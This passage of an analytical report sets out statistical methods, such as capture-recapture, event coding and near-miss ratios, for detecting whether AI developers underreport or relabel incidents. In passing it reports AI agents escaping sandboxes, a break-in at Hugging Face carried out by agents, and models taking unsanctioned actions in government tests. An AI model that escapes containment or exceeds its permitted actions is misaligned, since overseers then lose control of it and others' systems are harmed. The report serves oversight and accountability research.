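| Later, more silence | 20 | 30 | 6 | 100 | 20% |
| Later, fewer failures | 20 | 15 | 6 | 50 | 40% |
| Later, relabelling that hides half the matches | 40 | 30 | 6 | 200 | 20% |

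The company's list shrinks to 20 incidents in both the second and third rows. In the second row, the estimated total stays at 100, so the share of incidents the company reports falls from 40% to 20%. In the third row, the estimated total halves too, so the company still reports 40% and is as open as before.

Relabelling can cause a false alarm. In the last row, the company still reports everything it used to, but an analyst doesn't realise that the company's "containment fault" and the outsiders' "sandbox escape" are the same incident. The overlap halves and the estimated total doubles. If the analyst didn't recognise the relabelled reports as AI incidents at all, the numbers would be the same as if the company hadn't reported them.

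Estimates from lists this short are also imprecise. With a standard correction for small samples, the 95% interval for the first total runs from about 65 to 129. The company's share of the outsiders' incidents fell from 12 of 30 to 6 of 30, but even that drop is inconclusive, because one that large would occur by chance about one time in six. If every number were four times larger, the drop would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand.

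### When both lists come from the newspapers

The formula assumes that incidents on one list are no more likely than others to be on the second list. Press coverage can easily make this assumption false. Suppose newspapers cover 50 of 100 incidents. The company reports only 40 of those 50, and outsiders compile a list of 30 from the same newspapers. About 24 incidents will be on both lists, so the estimated total will be 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. This estimate omits the 50 incidents that no newspaper covered, so the company seems to have reported 80% of incidents when it reported 40%.

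The problem gets worse if sources become afraid to talk to reporters. If newspapers then cover only 25 of the 100 incidents, the lists might shrink to 20 and 15, with 12 incidents on both. The estimated total falls to 25 and the company's share stays at 80%, so a severe chilling effect looks like an improvement in safety. Comparing the AI Incident Database with the OECD's monitor could produce this error, since both are built from news reports.

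*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) produced a similar failure under controlled conditions. Theodoro replayed AI agents' recorded actions, between 316 and 353 per run, while briefly shutting down the software that delivered two logs. Both logs lost records in the same outages, much as two incident lists miss the same unreported stories. The 95% interval estimated from those two logs contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was 54 actions too low on average. When the logs were instead compared with a different kind of record, the state in which the agents had left the system, the interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs, mostly because the laptop went to sleep or was running on battery.

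An analyst therefore needs a second list from another source, such as the records of websites that agents visited. Outsiders' lists often depend on each other. For example, within hours of Reuters' report on the German wiki, a researcher had given the published data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases on other sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). This dependence matters less if the analyst combines all the outsiders' lists into one, as Theodoro did with the two logs. But the analyst should credit the company only with incidents it had recorded before outsiders published them, because otherwise a company that admits only what reporters have already found will look candid.

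The lists can also overlap too little. Journalists who look for what a company has hidden will find few incidents that it has disclosed. If only 4 of their 30 were on the company's list, the estimate would rise to 300. And an escape that never left the company's network could not appear on an outsiders' list, so the method is of little use for incidents like the evaluator's harmless sandbox escape.

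Matching the entries is hard because AI incidents have no shared identification number. When Theodoro matched records by what an action did instead of by an exact identification number, the interval contained the true count only 40% of the time in one setting, down from about 95%. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC, another public collection, and finds that they store different details about each case. AIAAIC also accepts "controversies", which may not involve a particular event.

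### Coding the event instead of the word

Relabelling is easier to detect than silence because the report still exists. Coders can read each report without its title and record what the model did. They can then compare the share of reports that describe behavior such as a model evading its controls with the share that use a term such as "loss of control".

Suppose 20% of incident reports describe an event that a politically sensitive risk term covers, and 18% use the term. If a year later 20% still describe such an event but only 8% use the term, people are relabelling. If the share describing such an event also falls to 8%, relabelling alone can't explain the drop, and the analyst has to determine whether people are withholding reports or models have become safer.

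Road safety researchers have a good way to test this kind of method. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) uses other features of a crash to estimate how many crashes involved animals, including any that officials miscoded. To test the method, the researchers relabelled a quarter, half or three-quarters of the confirmed animal crashes, then compared the number it estimated were missing with the number they had relabelled. AI researchers could do the same by rewriting some "loss of control" reports as "containment faults" and giving them to coders who didn't know which ones had changed.

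Allmendinger and colleagues coded AI incidents by type of risk and compared them with companies' securities filings. The share of incidents whose type of risk the company never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For discrimination and toxic content that harmed groups or society, it fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since. This is decent evidence that large public companies did not drop bias, a politically sensitive subject, from their filings. But a vague warning about the right type of risk counted as disclosure, and the study leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

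The method has two weaknesses. That study first searched for sentences that named AI or a related technology, so it might have missed a filing that used only the term "Super Intelligence" unless the search terms included it. Also, a report that contains only the phrase "security finding" doesn't have enough detail for coders to classify.

### Comparing developers

Another test would follow the economists' study of American universities and check whether disclosure fell more at developers that depend heavily on federal contracts. This would be harder because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, whereas the economists could compare thousands of papers from many universities. Five companies account for 76% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to filings.

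With six developers, three of them dependent on contracts, there are only 20 ways to choose three companies from the six. Even if the three dependent companies showed the three largest falls in disclosure, that would happen by chance one time in 20, and measuring disclosure more carefully would not lower that probability. It is also hard to separate the effect of depending on contracts from other differences between the companies, such as Anthropic's habit of publicising risks and its dispute with the Pentagon.

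Comparing documents from the same company might work better. If OpenAI described the same incident to the EU's AI Office as "misalignment" and to a US agency as a "security event", the model, the staff and the company's general attitude to disclosure could not explain the difference, though the two agencies' forms still could.

### Near misses and serious incidents

A company can leave a near miss out of its records more easily than an incident that has damaged someone else's systems, so a chilling effect should reduce reports of near misses first. If a developer reports 200 near misses and 10 serious incidents one year, then 80 and 10 the next, the ratio of near misses to serious incidents falls from 20 to 8, and one could reasonably suspect the developer of withholding reports. If the second year's figures are 100 and 5 instead, the ratio stays at 20, which fits better with safer models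 or less testing.

But the ratio can change for other reasons. More capable models may turn what used to be near misses into successful break-ins, which would lower the ratio even if everyone reported everything. Better sandboxes would raise it. With only ten serious incidents, a difference of two or three would also change the ratio noticeably. A revised definition would make earlier and later ratios impossible to compare, and the federal agencies introduced their definition only in October 2026.

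It would help to know how many times a model could have failed. Britain's AI Security Institute published that number for its July tests, in which Claude Mythos 5 took 17 unsanctioned actions across 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol took two across 35. Readers can use such figures to calculate a rate and compare it with later tests, if the tasks and safeguards stay the same. For much the same reason, Lemieux and Abouzeid want reporting systems to count contained cases as well as failures.

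### Who has the missing data?

Most of the evidence these tests need already exists, but outsiders can't see it.

| Missing data | Who holds them | What they would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Logs, numbers of test runs and monitoring coverage | Developers | Whether failures became rarer |
| Internal reports and their earlier drafts | Developers and government testers | Whether someone changed a label or removed a finding |
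| Incident reports and the dates they arrived | The EU's AI Office and state agencies | Whether a company told regulators what it kept from the public |
| Unpublished test results | CAISSI and the National Security Agency | What officials withheld |
| Claims for losses involving AI | Insurers | Which incidents cost money but never reached the press |

Even invited investigators may not see everything. For its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, METR (2026) received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages posted by agents. The data missed a small fraction of the activity, and OpenAI redacted some figures. There was also so much to read that METR had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which it called "often-unreliable".

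Regulators could release some facts without exposing trade secrets, such as the date when the European Commission received OpenAI's report on the German wiki.

Insurers may hold the most promising independent list of AI incidents, because a company that wants its insurer to pay has to report the loss. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends a shared incident database that combines public reports with insurers' private data. It also notes that most of the risk from AI agents currently falls under ordinary cyber and liability policies, where insurers haven't priced it separately. Someone would therefore have to identify the AI cases from the details of each claim, and a near miss that caused no loss would produce no claim.

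The hardest gap to fill is in the record from before the political changes. California began requiring incident reports in January 2026, so its emergency office has at most nine months of mandatory reports from before the "Super Intelligence" order, and none from before the renamings of 2025.
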